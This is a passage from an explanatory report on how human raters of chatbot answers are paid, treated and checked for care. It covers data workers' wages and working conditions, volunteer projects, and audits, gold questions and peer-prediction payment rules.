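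A five-cent bonus didn't improve proofreading, but larger bonuses did, and each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more mistakes found. Asking workers to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes others found produced similar results, although the evidence for the 25% target was weaker. Asking them to find all of those mistakes didn't clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Ho and colleagues then asked workers whether pairs of pictures were identical. Those with a performance bonus did better than every other group, including people who received the same maximum amount unconditionally. But a bonus had little or no effect on copying out handwriting, where workers without one already got 95.2% of the words right. It didn't help with transcribing heavily accented speech either, even though workers without a bonus got only 75.4% right. People who spent longer did better at proofreading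 and comparing pictures, but not at the two transcription tasks.

The researchers conclude that performance pay works only when extra effort can improve the result. They recommend a small trial at fixed pay to see whether slower workers produce better work. Such a trial wouldn't be conclusive, because slower workers may also be more skilled or conscientious.

Some comparisons of chatbot answers probably resemble proofreading. A rater who runs two programs, for example, may find that one doesn't work. But rereading the two answers about the gold and silver necklaces probably won't change whether someone prefers a long answer or a short one. A bonus for effort should therefore improve ratings of code more than ratings that depend on taste. None of these experiments tested this directly. Their tasks also took only minutes, so they can't show how people respond after months of rating.

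### What the work paid in 2025 and 2026

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.

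Unpaid waiting lowers a rater's real wage. A rater who works 29 hours a week at $15 an hour makes $435. If they also wait eight hours without pay, they earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

The survey also suggests that employers sometimes make careful work difficult. More than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These percentages may not hold for the whole workforce, since a survey by campaigning organisations may reach dissatisfied workers more easily than contented ones. The survey also covers data work in general, not just the rating of chatbot answers.

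Individual accounts show in more detail how raters end up earning less than the advertised rate, although they can't show how common this is. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes a student called R who set mathematics problems for a model and corrected its reasoning on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. His first two hours, spent on onboarding, were unpaid. Outlier advertised $50 an hour, but about half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. If the model solved one of his problems too quickly, he wasn't paid for the time he had spent on that problem.

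Suppose R worked ten hours, spent half of them reviewing, and lost one of the other five to problems that were too easy. He would earn $325, or $32.50 an hour. Counting the two hours of onboarding, he would earn about $27 an hour, a little over half the advertised rate.

A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria rated and corrected model answers for a leading AI company through a recruitment platform. Soon after she started, the client cut the time allowed for each task, and she earned nothing for any task that ran over. The project also tripled its workforce, so tasks disappeared within seconds of being posted. Victoria went from 20 paid hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. Her colleagues worried that they could lose the work over a single poor mark.

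Raters can also lose their work without warning. Outlier sent R a message saying that it had deactivated his account and couldn't give details of the violation. Another of Bianet's interviewees, Deniz, had spent two years on a project for the Russian technology company Yandex when he and about 30 teammates learned by email that it had ended. Yandex paid less than Outlier or its competitor Mercor, but until then it had offered steadier work and more help from human team leaders.

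Sudden losses of work could weaken raters' incentive to be careful. Closing an account is a strong penalty because the rater loses future income, but raters who expect to lose that income soon, however well they work, have less to lose by guessing. Raters whose accounts are closed without explanation also don't learn what to do differently.

Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, describes an extreme case of time pressure from her research in 2023 and 2024. Brazilian workers who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the data company Appen had to judge 40 items an hour, or one every 90 seconds, on subjects as complicated as politics and floods. They earned $3.50 for an hour completed successfully, and in many cases received nothing. They weren't rating chatbot answers, but a rater with 90 seconds to verify a factual answer would face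 the same time pressure.

Appen and Meta declined to answer Dias's questions at the time. Appen later told SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigated the industry, that it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and that its workers had access to counselling. Scale AI told SOMO that platforms offer flexible earnings to people who choose when and how much they work. Amazon, which uses both companies, said it was committed to continuous improvement and worked with suppliers to protect workers. Many workers value the flexibility, as AWU-CWA and TechEquity acknowledge, but it is of limited use when there are no tasks. In these replies, none of the companies addressed unpaid waiting or unexplained closures.

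Some of these complaints have led to lawsuits. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and the misclassification of workers as contractors. The settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true. Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation, faces a class action alleging wage theft. Lawsuits against Mercor, also in April 2026, followed a security breach that exposed workers' recorded interviews and screenshots.

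### What volunteers get

Volunteers receive rewards other than money. Some websites give visitors free use of chatbots in return for votes (covered in a later section). Other projects offer volunteers public credit, points, a place in a ranking or the chance to help a cause they believe in.

These rewards can distort ratings too. A visitor who came for a free answer may not care about judging it. Points for each completed task encourage speed, much as a fee per task does. A shared cause may attract careful raters, but some of them will also have strong views about how the model should behave.

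Open Assistant, a project to build a free and open alternative to ChatGPT, rewarded its volunteers with points and places on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts and answers, rated one another's messages for quality and ranked competing answers. The project's paper, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), reports 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings.

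The project awarded some points for finishing a task and more if other volunteers later ranked the answer highly. Volunteers could lose points if others marked their answers as spam, and moderators reviewed flagged messages. Making some points depend on later rankings gave volunteers a reason to write well, but it also rewarded them for writing whatever other volunteers liked. The most active volunteers contributed much more than the rest, so the ratings mainly reflect the tastes of a smaller group than all 13,500 volunteers.

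Aya, a project organised by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, recruited 2,997 contributors in 119 countries to make training data in 65 languages. They produced about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers, an average of about 68 each, according to *Aya Dataset* (2024). Contributors mostly wrote and edited, but they also reviewed one another's changes. Many contributed only once or twice, and in some languages a few volunteers supplied much of the data. Peer review is weaker in those languages because there are fewer people to catch a mistake or question an unusual preference.

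Contributors in many of Aya's languages probably volunteered in part because they wanted a model that works well in their language. A company could try to recruit more contributors by paying them, but payment might put off some people who were already helping.

### Whether payment drives out other motives

Economists and psychologists call this effect crowding out. They argue that someone who does a job out of interest or duty may start to treat it as a transaction once money is involved, and then do less if the pay is low. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which college students answered 50 IQ-test questions. Students who earned a large enough bonus for correct answers did better than those with no bonus, but students who earned a very small one did worse.

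If volunteer raters behave the same way, paying them two cents a comparison could be worse than paying nothing. But Ho and colleagues note that not all psychologists accept this explanation. They also cite Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 papers, which found that performance pay improved average results on tasks where effort helps. Crowding out may therefore be a risk mainly with token payments.

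The Planet Hunters study gives some evidence on whether paid workers care less than volunteers. Mao and colleagues gave paid workers graphs that volunteers had already examined. Some of the graphs contained artificial dips, so the researchers knew the correct answers. With a suitable payment scheme, the paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers and may have been faster. A significant share stopped because they worried about the quality of their work, although they would have earned more by continuing. They may have taken pride in doing the job properly or feared a rejection that would lower their approval rating.

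Being paid doesn't always stop raters from enjoying the work. R told circe that he liked looking for problems that would beat the model, even though Outlier was paying him to do it.

None of this shows what would happen if a volunteer project began to pay. The paid workers in the Planet Hunters study were different people from the volunteers, and had come to Mechanical Turk to earn money. A project could test crowding out directly by paying a random half of the people who already rate answers for free, and later ending the payments. If the paid half then rated less carefully than the others, or left sooner, the payment would have displaced some of their original motivation.

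## Checking raters with audits, repeated questions and known answers, and paying for the result

To reward careful raters, a developer first has to identify them. The developer can have an expert label some of the same comparisons, show the rater some comparisons twice without saying so, or mix in gold questions, which are comparisons with a known, clear answer. Each check produces a score, which the developer uses to try to estimate the rater's careful share η, the fraction of comparisons that the rater considers instead of choosing at random.

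### Asking an expert

In an expert audit, the developer draws a random sample of a rater's comparisons, an expert labels them independently, and the developer counts how often the two agree. Liu and colleagues worked out how often that should happen. Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A, and q the probability that the expert does. A rater with careful share η agrees with the expert with probability

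P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) = (1 + cη)/2

where c is 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), averaged over the audited comparisons.

The number c is high when the comparisons are clear-cut and the expert shares the rater's tastes. If both would choose A 80% of the time, c is 0.36, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 68% of the time. If careful raters split evenly, c is 0, and reading the answers doesn't improve agreement. If the expert and the rater have opposite tastes, c is negative, and a careful rater agrees with the expert less often than someone flipping a coin.

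Suppose c is 0.3. A rater who considers every comparison (η = 1) agrees with the expert 65% of the time, and one who considers four in five (η = 0.8) agrees 62% of the time. To tell them apart, the developer needs enough audited labels for a three-point difference to stand out from chance. If the developer accepts a 5% risk of failing the careful rater and a 5% risk of passing the other one, the standard approximation is

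n ≈ (1.645 × (0.477 + 0.485) / 0.03)² ≈ 2,800

Here 0.477 and 0.485 are the standard deviations of a single agree-or-disagree result for the two raters, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve.

Comparisons of long research reports by experts suggest a realistic value for c. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. If they were all careful, c was about 0.43, and an audit would need about 1,250 labels. Agreement also varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. If kappa roughly equals c, an audit would need about 850 labels for a rater working on law and about 2,000 for one working on the arts.

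Instead of just counting agreements, an auditor can get better results by giving an unusual choice more weight on an easy comparison than on a close one. Liu and colleagues calculated how well this could work at best, using an imaginary auditor who knows exactly how careful people would split on every comparison. On three of their four datasets, even this auditor needed 100 to 500 labels per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear-cut. These figures are minimums, since no real auditor knows how everyone else would vote.

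If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to relabel several hundred of them for each weekly check. A company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating instead, as Liu and colleagues point out, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

OpenAI used an audit to choose the raters for InstructGPT. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it compared applicants' judgements with those of its researchers and counted agreement below 75% against an applicant, but didn't reject anyone automatically for it. This was a demanding standard, since the raters OpenAI hired agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. An applicant whose true rate of agreement with the researchers was 73% would have about a 60% chance of scoring below 75% on a test of 50 comparisons.

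The paper argues that OpenAI wanted raters to extend the researchers' own judgement. Turning down a careful applicant with different tastes makes sense for that purpose, but a developer who wants to learn what people in general prefer would be discarding valid opinions by doing so.

### Asking the rater twice

In a self-consistency check, the developer picks some of a rater's comparisons at random, shows each one again later and records whether the two choices match. Survey designers have long done something similar. A rater who flips a coin will match half the time. A careful rater should match much more often, but not always, because people make slips and change their minds. Liu and colleagues describe this inconsistency with a number that we can call d. When a rater is careful, their two labels differ with probability d/2. Overall, the probability of a match is

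P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − d)/2

This formula doesn't depend on anyone else's tastes, so a careful rater with unusual opinions can pass. If d is 0.1, a rater who considers every comparison matches 95% of the time, and one who considers four in five matches 86% of the time. The difference is nine percentage points instead of three, and the same calculation as before gives about 110 repeated comparisons instead of 2,800 audited ones. The developer also doesn't have to pay an expert.

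Catching someone who never reads the answers takes far fewer repeats. With ten repeats and a pass mark of eight matches, a rater who flips a coin would pass about 5% of the time, and a fully careful rater would fail about 1% of the time. But developers can't always collect 110 repeats from each rater. The raters in Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset contributed 20 to 30 labels each on average.

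The formula also assumes that a rater either reads a comparison both times or guesses both times. A rater who reads 80% of comparisons (η = 0.8) but decides afresh each time would read both showings only 64% of the time. The rater's two answers would match 78.8% of the time, and a developer who applied the formula would conclude that the rater reads only 64% of comparisons.

### How consistent careful people are

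Repeats have a large advantage over audits only if d is small, as Liu and colleagues expect it to be. In their simulations of payment, they set d at 0.02 and tried other values up to 0.20.

Evidence from real raters suggests that d can be much higher. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choices 68% of the time after three days. If they were careful throughout, d was 0.64. Some may have switched to "about the same", an option that Liu and colleagues' model doesn't include. But even if the true repeat rate was 79%, near the top of the margin of error for such a small study, d would be 0.42.

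The developer can't tell from the match rate whether d is high or η is low. If d were 0.1, the same 68% would mean that participants considered only 40% of the comparisons. To estimate η, the developer needs to get d from another source, such as trusted raters who do the same task after the same delay. The researchers didn't blame the participants. They tested their models only on comparisons where people had called one answer much better, because those choices were more consistent.

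In two datasets of people's scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also found that the typical rater, not just a few unreliable ones, treated similar prompts inconsistently. The prompts weren't identical, so raters may have had good reasons for some of the differences.

People may be steadier when they judge something more concrete. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average changes were so small that every changed score must have moved by one point. On such a scale, the size of a change is a better sign of a rater's care than whether the two scores match exactly.

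The table shows how much the number of checks depends on c and d. The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed to tell η = 1 from η = 0.8 with a 5% risk of each type of error.

| Check | Score if η = 1 | Score if η = 0.8 | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, c = 0.3 | 65% | 62% | 2,800 |
| Audit, c = 0.43 | 71.4% | 67.1% | 1,250 |
| Repeats, d = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Repeats, d = 0.64 | 68% | 64.4% | 1,900 |

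By Liu and colleagues' rule, repeats are more informative than audits when 1 − d is greater than c. With d at 0.64, 1 − d is 0.36, which is less than the c of 0.43 for the experts who compared research reports. These figures don't show that audits are better, because they come from different people doing different tasks, but they are reason enough that a developer should measure d before relying on repeats.

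Whether it is better to check a rater by repeating a question or by comparing their answer with a colleague's depends partly on why people disagree. Suppose careful people split 80 to 20 between answers A and B. If each of them has a firm opinion, a careful rater will always match their own earlier choice but will agree with a random colleague only 68% of the time, so the repeat is much more informative. But if every person wavers, choosing A four times in five, a careful rater will match their own earlier choice no more often than a colleague's, and the repeat has no advantage.

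### Raters who are consistent without reading

A rater's choices can also match for reasons unrelated to care. Someone who flips a coin the first time, then remembers and repeats every choice, will match 100% of the time. Someone who remembers only 72% of the repeated comparisons, and flips a coin again for the rest, will match 86% of the time, the same rate as a rater with d at 0.1 who considers four in five.

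The developer can make it harder for raters to remember their earlier choices by hiding those choices and waiting longer before repeating a question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did both. But a longer wait gives careful raters more time to change their minds, which raises d and makes the check less informative.

A rater who always picks the answer on the left will also match their earlier choice every time if the answers stay in the same place. If the developer swaps the answers before the repeat, this rater will never match. A rater who picks at random would still match half the time, so a score near zero points to a habit of picking one side. The developer should swap every repeated pair or score swapped and unswapped pairs separately. If half of the pairs are swapped and the scores are combined, the rater who always picks the left will match 50% of the time and look like one who picks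 at random.

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't expose a rater who always picks the longer one, because the swap doesn't change which is longer. To catch this rater, the developer needs comparisons in which the shorter answer is clearly better.

### Gold questions

Suppose a developer has a set of gold questions that careful raters get right 95% of the time. The correct answer is the longer one in half of them and appears on the left in half of them. The next table compares how different raters would do on repeated questions and on these gold questions.

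| Rater | Matches, same order | Matches, order swapped | Gold questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers everything (d = 0.1) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flips a coin, then remembers | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always picks the left answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Gold questions catch all four careless raters, but they have to be well chosen. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements. The correct answer must be clear, or a careful rater could lose pay for an honest opinion. The question must also resemble the ordinary comparisons. If raters can recognise gold questions, they can read those carefully and guess on everything else, and their score won't reflect the rest of their work.

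Some check questions don't need an expert to establish the right answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical answers, which should get the highest score for similarity. Raters gave them that score in 46 of 48 judgements. But identical answers are easy to spot, so this kind of question can't show whether a rater reads difficult comparisons properly.

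To find gold questions that look ordinary, Liu and colleagues propose choosing them from the comparisons the developer already wants raters to label. A reward model scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a predicted probability r that people prefer answer A. The certainty of the prediction is

certainty = 2 × |r − 1/2|

The certainty is 0 when the reward model predicts an even split and close to 1 when it predicts that nearly everyone will choose the same answer. For example, if the scores differ by 2.94, r is 0.95 and the certainty is 0.9. The developer takes the comparisons with the highest certainty, and human experts can then remove any that are unsuitable.

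Liu and colleagues tested this on six preference datasets. Among the 10% of comparisons where the reward model's confidence was highest, its prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in most datasets. Some mismatches may be errors in the datasets. But if one gold question in ten had the wrong recorded answer and a rater had to get both of two gold questions right, a perfect rater would fail 19% of the time. The human experts' review is therefore important if gold questions affect pay.

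### The experiment with 90 raters

Liu and colleagues then compared their gold questions with a common survey attention check, an instruction to select a particular option. They recruited 90 raters on Prolific and asked each to choose the safer answer in nine comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Two of the nine were checks. For 45 raters, these were gold questions that looked like the other comparisons. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular answer. All raters got a fixed fee, plus a bonus of half that fee if they passed both checks.

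The researchers measured how often each rater chose the answer that the dataset recorded as better in the other seven comparisons.

| Type of check | Passed both checks | Failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention checks with instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, raters who passed did better on the seven ordinary comparisons than raters who failed. The difference was 11.1 percentage points (about 0.8 of a comparison) with gold questions and 7.0 points (about 0.5 of a comparison) in the other group. Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions are better at identifying careful raters. The evidence for this is weak, because with only 45 raters in each group, chance could easily make one difference that much larger than the other.

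The attention checks also had a flaw that may have made the raters look worse. In one comparison, the request was for ways to use social media to make an ex feel bad. The added sentence told raters to select the answer that gave harmful advice, but their general instructions were to choose the safer answer. A careful rater who followed the general instructions would have failed the check.

The ordinary comparisons weren't typical either. Liu and colleagues used only those where a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90%, so that they could count choices as right or wrong. This was reasonable for measuring accuracy, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well gold questions predict care on close comparisons. It also had no group without a bonus, so we can't tell whether gold questions made anyone read more carefully.

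### Whether gold questions favour some raters

A reward model is trained on earlier raters' choices, so the probability it gives to one answer being better partly reflects how strongly those raters agreed. Suppose they nearly always preferred a confident answer to a cautious one, even when the confident answer was wrong. The reward model could then give confident answers a probability near 1 of being better, and the developer could choose a comparison where the confident answer is wrong as a gold question. A new rater who checked the facts would fail it, while one who shared the bias would pass. If raters who failed quit or were dropped, the next reward model would be trained on choices from a group that shared the bias even more uniformly.

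The test on six datasets can't rule this out, because it compares the reward model with recorded preferences that may contain the same bias. Human experts can reduce the risk if they check each answer themselves before they see which one the reward model prefers. They can also include questions on which the reward model is wrong but the facts are clear. A rater with unusual tastes should still do well on good gold questions, since each has one answer that is clearly better regardless of taste.

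Choosing the most certain comparisons may also make gold questions easier to recognise, because one with an obviously bad answer stands out when most comparisons in the dataset are close. A rater who notices this could read the first few lines of each answer, choose carefully when one is clearly worse and guess when both seem reasonable. The rater would get a high score without considering any of the difficult comparisons. The developer could discourage this with gold questions in which the error appears only on close reading, such as a wrong figure near the end of a good answer.

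Raters can also recognise gold questions when they are reused. If three raters see each ordinary comparison but everyone sees the same 20 gold questions, raters who compare notes can soon work out which questions they have all seen. In 2018, Checco and colleagues described attacks on gold questions by groups of workers. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because a small set is easier to exploit. A developer can also replace the questions regularly. In 2011, Oleson and colleagues proposed automating this by altering previously labelled examples to create new questions with known answers.

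### Paying for the score

Economists call the developer's difficulty a principal-agent problem. The developer (the principal) wants careful work but can't observe η, which the rater (the agent) chooses after learning how the developer will calculate their pay. Liu and colleagues assume that the rater weighs the benefit of the pay against the effort of reading, and that each increase in care takes at least as much effort as the last. The rater will also turn down the job if it leaves them worse off than not working.

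If the developer could see η, they could agree on a level of care with the rater and pay just enough to make it worthwhile for the rater. Liu and colleagues use this ideal as a benchmark. A developer who sees only the results of n checks will do worse, and Liu and colleagues calculate how fast the shortfall shrinks as n increases.

One simple scheme is to pay a bonus to every rater whose score reaches a pass mark. Suppose the developer uses repeated comparisons, d is 0.1, and the pass mark is 90%. With 100 repeats, a rater who considers 95% of comparisons has about an 89% chance of the bonus. Considering all of them raises the chance to about 99%, which may be worth the effort. With 1,000 repeats, a rater who considers 95% has a chance above 99.9%, and so gains almost nothing by considering the rest.

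More checks make the score more reliable, but they also make it safer for the rater to do just enough to pass. In this example, a rater who is careful on about 89% of items has an expected score of exactly 90%. The rater will work somewhat above that level to allow for bad luck, but Liu and colleagues show that this margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n) as the number of checks, n, grows.

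A developer who wants a particular level of care therefore has to set the pass mark only slightly below it. Raters who work at that level will occasionally miss the bonus through bad luck, with a probability roughly proportional to 1/√(n log n). Raters who dislike risk want higher pay to accept this uncertainty, so the developer's shortfall shrinks at the same slow rate. If raters kept η fixed whatever the pass mark, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as n increased.

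Another scheme, which economists call a linear contract, pays in proportion to the share of checks a rater passes. Each additional check passed earns the same amount, whether the rater's score is 80% or 95%, so there is no pass mark above which a rater can ease off without losing pay. Good and bad luck average out over many checks, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no other scheme can make it shrink at a faster rate.

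At these rates, if the developer increases the number of checks from 100 to 10,000, the shortfall becomes about 100 times smaller with linear pay, but only about 14 times smaller with a pass-or-fail bonus. The rates describe behavior for large n and leave out constant factors, so they don't show which scheme is cheaper with, say, 30 checks.

The kind of check matters as well as the number. For linear pay, the shortfall is inversely proportional to n multiplied by the Fisher information, which measures how much one check reveals about a small change in η. For an audit, it equals

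c² / (1 − c²η²)

and for repeats, 1 − d takes the place of c. If the target is η = 0.8, an audit with c = 0.3 provides about 0.096 units of information per check, while a repeat with d = 0.1 provides about 1.68. The developer would need roughly 18 times as many audited labels as repeated ones to get the same result.

In their work on gold questions, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that linear pay gives the developer less control than a pass mark over how much care raters take. A pass mark gives raters a clear standard. With linear pay, the level of care (η) depends on how each rater weighs the money against the effort, and if the developer misjudges this, η may be very different from what was intended. A rater who flips a coin also passes half of the repeats and earns half of the proportional pay, though the developer can compensate by lowering the fixed part.

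### What the theory assumes

Most of the difference between the schemes depends on raters being risk-averse, that is, preferring a certain payment to a gamble with the same average. For a rater who cared only about average pay, a single check would be enough. Suppose a rater needs $20η² to make up for the effort of working at careful share η, the developer wants η to be 0.8, and d is 0.1. The developer could pay the rater about $22.75 if one repeated comparison matched and charge the rater about $48.36 if it didn't. At η = 0.8, the average payment would be $12.80, just enough to cover the rater's effort, and any other η would leave the rater worse off.

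Few people would accept a job on those terms, so Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike risk and that wages have upper and lower limits.

The other important assumption is that raters can choose any level of care between 0 and 1. Frick, Iijima and Ishii studied workers who choose from a fixed list of effort levels, such as reading everything, half or nothing. There, a pass-or-fail bonus works very well, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially. The developer can set the pass mark between two levels, so a rater who eases off at all must drop to the next level down and will probably fail. With continuous effort, a rater can always skip just one more comparison.

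Liu and colleagues consider continuous effort more realistic, and a rater with 1,000 comparisons can indeed skip almost any number of them. But some people may work more by habit, reading everything on a good day and nothing when tired, which is closer to choosing between fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues' results on the two schemes come from proofs and simulations, so they don't establish how real raters behave. The Prolific experiment used only a pass-or-fail bonus and didn't compare it with linear pay.

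The theory also assumes that a rater can improve their score only by taking more care, but a rater paid for consistency can do better by always choosing the longer answer. Their choices would match on every repeat and earn the full payment, while a fully careful rater with d at 0.1 would earn 95% of it. Basing half of the score on gold questions would reduce the shortcut's score to 75%, but that is still as much as a rater would earn by honestly considering 56% of the comparisons. If the score depended only on gold questions, and raters couldn't recognise them, the shortcut would pay no better than flipping a coin.

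## Paying raters by comparison with other raters

A gold question needs a known answer, and most comparisons don't have one. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to pay raters according to how their labels relate to other raters' labels, an approach they call peer prediction. The aim is a payment rule under which raters earn the most by reading both answers and reporting honestly, even though nobody establishes which answer was right.

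To see how the main rules differ, suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one and always shows the new model's answer on the left, as answer A. Answer A is better in 70% of comparisons. Careful raters recognise the better answer 80% of the time, whether it is A or B, and make their mistakes independently. Raters earn points, which the developer converts into money.

### Paying for simple agreement

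The simplest rule, output agreement, gives a rater one point if a randomly chosen colleague picked the same answer. Two careful raters, each right 80% of the time, agree when both are right or both are wrong, so each earns 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 points on average. If all the raters say A without reading, they always agree and each earns 1.00.

If we ignore the effort of reading, careful, honest rating is still a Nash equilibrium here, which means that no rater can earn more by changing their behaviour while the others keep to theirs. A careful rater who prefers B can expect a careful colleague to prefer B 58% of the time, so reporting B pays better than reporting A. But always saying A is also an equilibrium, and it pays more for less work. This equilibrium is uninformative because the labels don't depend on what the answers contain. Even if every colleague is careful, a rater who always says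 A earns 0.62, only 0.06 less than a careful rater.

When one answer is nearly always better, honest rating is no longer an equilibrium. If the new model won 90% of comparisons, a rater who preferred B would expect a careful colleague to choose A 62% of the time, and would lose points by telling the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so paying for agreement discourages the report that other buyers most need.

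### Scoring a prediction instead of a match

Miller and colleagues proposed a rule under which the developer uses one rater's label to predict another's, then pays the first rater according to how good the prediction was. In one version, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the second rater's actual label.

In the example with 70%, a label for A implies a 74% chance that a careful colleague also says A. A label for B implies a 42% chance that the colleague says A and a 58% chance that they say B. A rater who prefers B therefore expects these scores:

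Reporting B: 0.42 × ln 0.42 + 0.58 × ln 0.58 = −0.68

Reporting A: 0.42 × ln 0.74 + 0.58 × ln 0.26 = −0.91

Honest labels pay better because they lead the developer to make the same prediction the rater would make. Even when the new model wins 90% of comparisons, an honest label for B scores −0.67 on average, while a false one scores −0.74. The scores are negative because they are logarithms of probabilities. The developer can add a constant to make them positive, or scale them up to reward careful rating more, without changing which label pays best.

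Raters don't have to calculate anything, but they must trust the developer to predict correctly. The developer has to know how often A is better and how accurate careful raters are. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating both from past ratings. Honesty is then a strict equilibrium, meaning that a rater does worse by lying if the other raters are honest. But raters earn more in another equilibrium, where they all say A. They then score ln 0.74, or −0.30, while careful raters score −0.61 on average.

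### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The next rule, the Bayesian truth serum, doesn't require the developer to know these probabilities. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest depends on whether the person's answer was more common than people predicted:

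score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose the new model, A, wins 90% of the time, but many raters judge a comparison in which B is better, and about 80% of them choose B. Because they are used to A winning, their average prediction for B's share is only 34.3%, so a label for B earns ln(0.80/0.343), or 0.85. A label for A earns about −1.17.

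A rater who prefers B can't be sure that this is one of the unusual cases. Averaged over both possibilities, they earn 0.13 by reporting B and lose 0.31 by reporting A, even though they expect most colleagues to choose A. Honesty earns them more because their own preference for B is evidence that B is more popular than others expect. Prelec claims that the method therefore removes all bias towards the consensus.

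That reasoning requires raters to share an understanding of how opinions might be distributed, and to treat their own opinions as evidence about everyone else's. *Collective Revelation* illustrates this with the question of whether people prefer red or white wine. The theory treats each person's taste as the result of an independent random event, such as a coin toss, whose probabilities the participants know.

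The truth serum also needs many raters per question. According to *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013), honesty is its best-paid equilibrium, but this is guaranteed only as the number of raters per question grows without limit. Nvidia's dataset has three to five labels per comparison. A later version works with small groups, but it lets everyone earn the maximum by always giving the same answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) adds that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities, and that asking for predictions as well as answers is awkward.

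### Subtracting agreement that needs no reading

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, raters submit only labels. A rater earns one point for agreeing with a colleague on a comparison they both judged. The developer then deducts a point if the rater's label on a second comparison matches the colleague's label on a third. Because the second and third comparisons are unrelated, those labels can match only by chance or habit.

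In the example, careful raters say A in 62% of comparisons (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Their labels on unrelated comparisons therefore match with probability 0.62² + 0.38², about 0.53, and they earn 0.68 − 0.53 = 0.15. Raters who all say A earn nothing, because they gain a point on the shared comparison and lose it on the unrelated ones. Raters who flip coins also earn nothing, because their labels match half the time on both.

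| Average points per comparison | All careful | All say A | All flip a coin | One says A, colleagues careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Scored prediction | −0.61 | −0.30 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| Agreement minus unrelated agreement | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raters don't need to know any probabilities, and the developer needs to know only that neither answer is always better. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest rating is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Raters earn the same if they all read carefully and then report the opposite of what they believe.

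Raters still earn less for being careful when their colleagues are careless. A rater who carefully considers a share η of comparisons, matched with a colleague who carefully considers a share η′, earns about 0.15 × η × η′. If colleagues consider only half of their comparisons, a fully careful rater's pay falls from about 0.15 to about 0.08.

### Scales with more than two labels

Many developers ask raters how much better one answer is than another, which creates a loophole. Suppose raters choose among three labels. The next table shows how much more often two careful raters give each pair of labels than they would by chance.

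| | A much better | A slightly better | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | +0.04 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| A slightly better | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| B better | −0.06 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule counts only identical labels as agreement, so honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.16. If everyone who prefers A says "slightly better", they earn 0.20, because the two positive off-diagonal entries also count.

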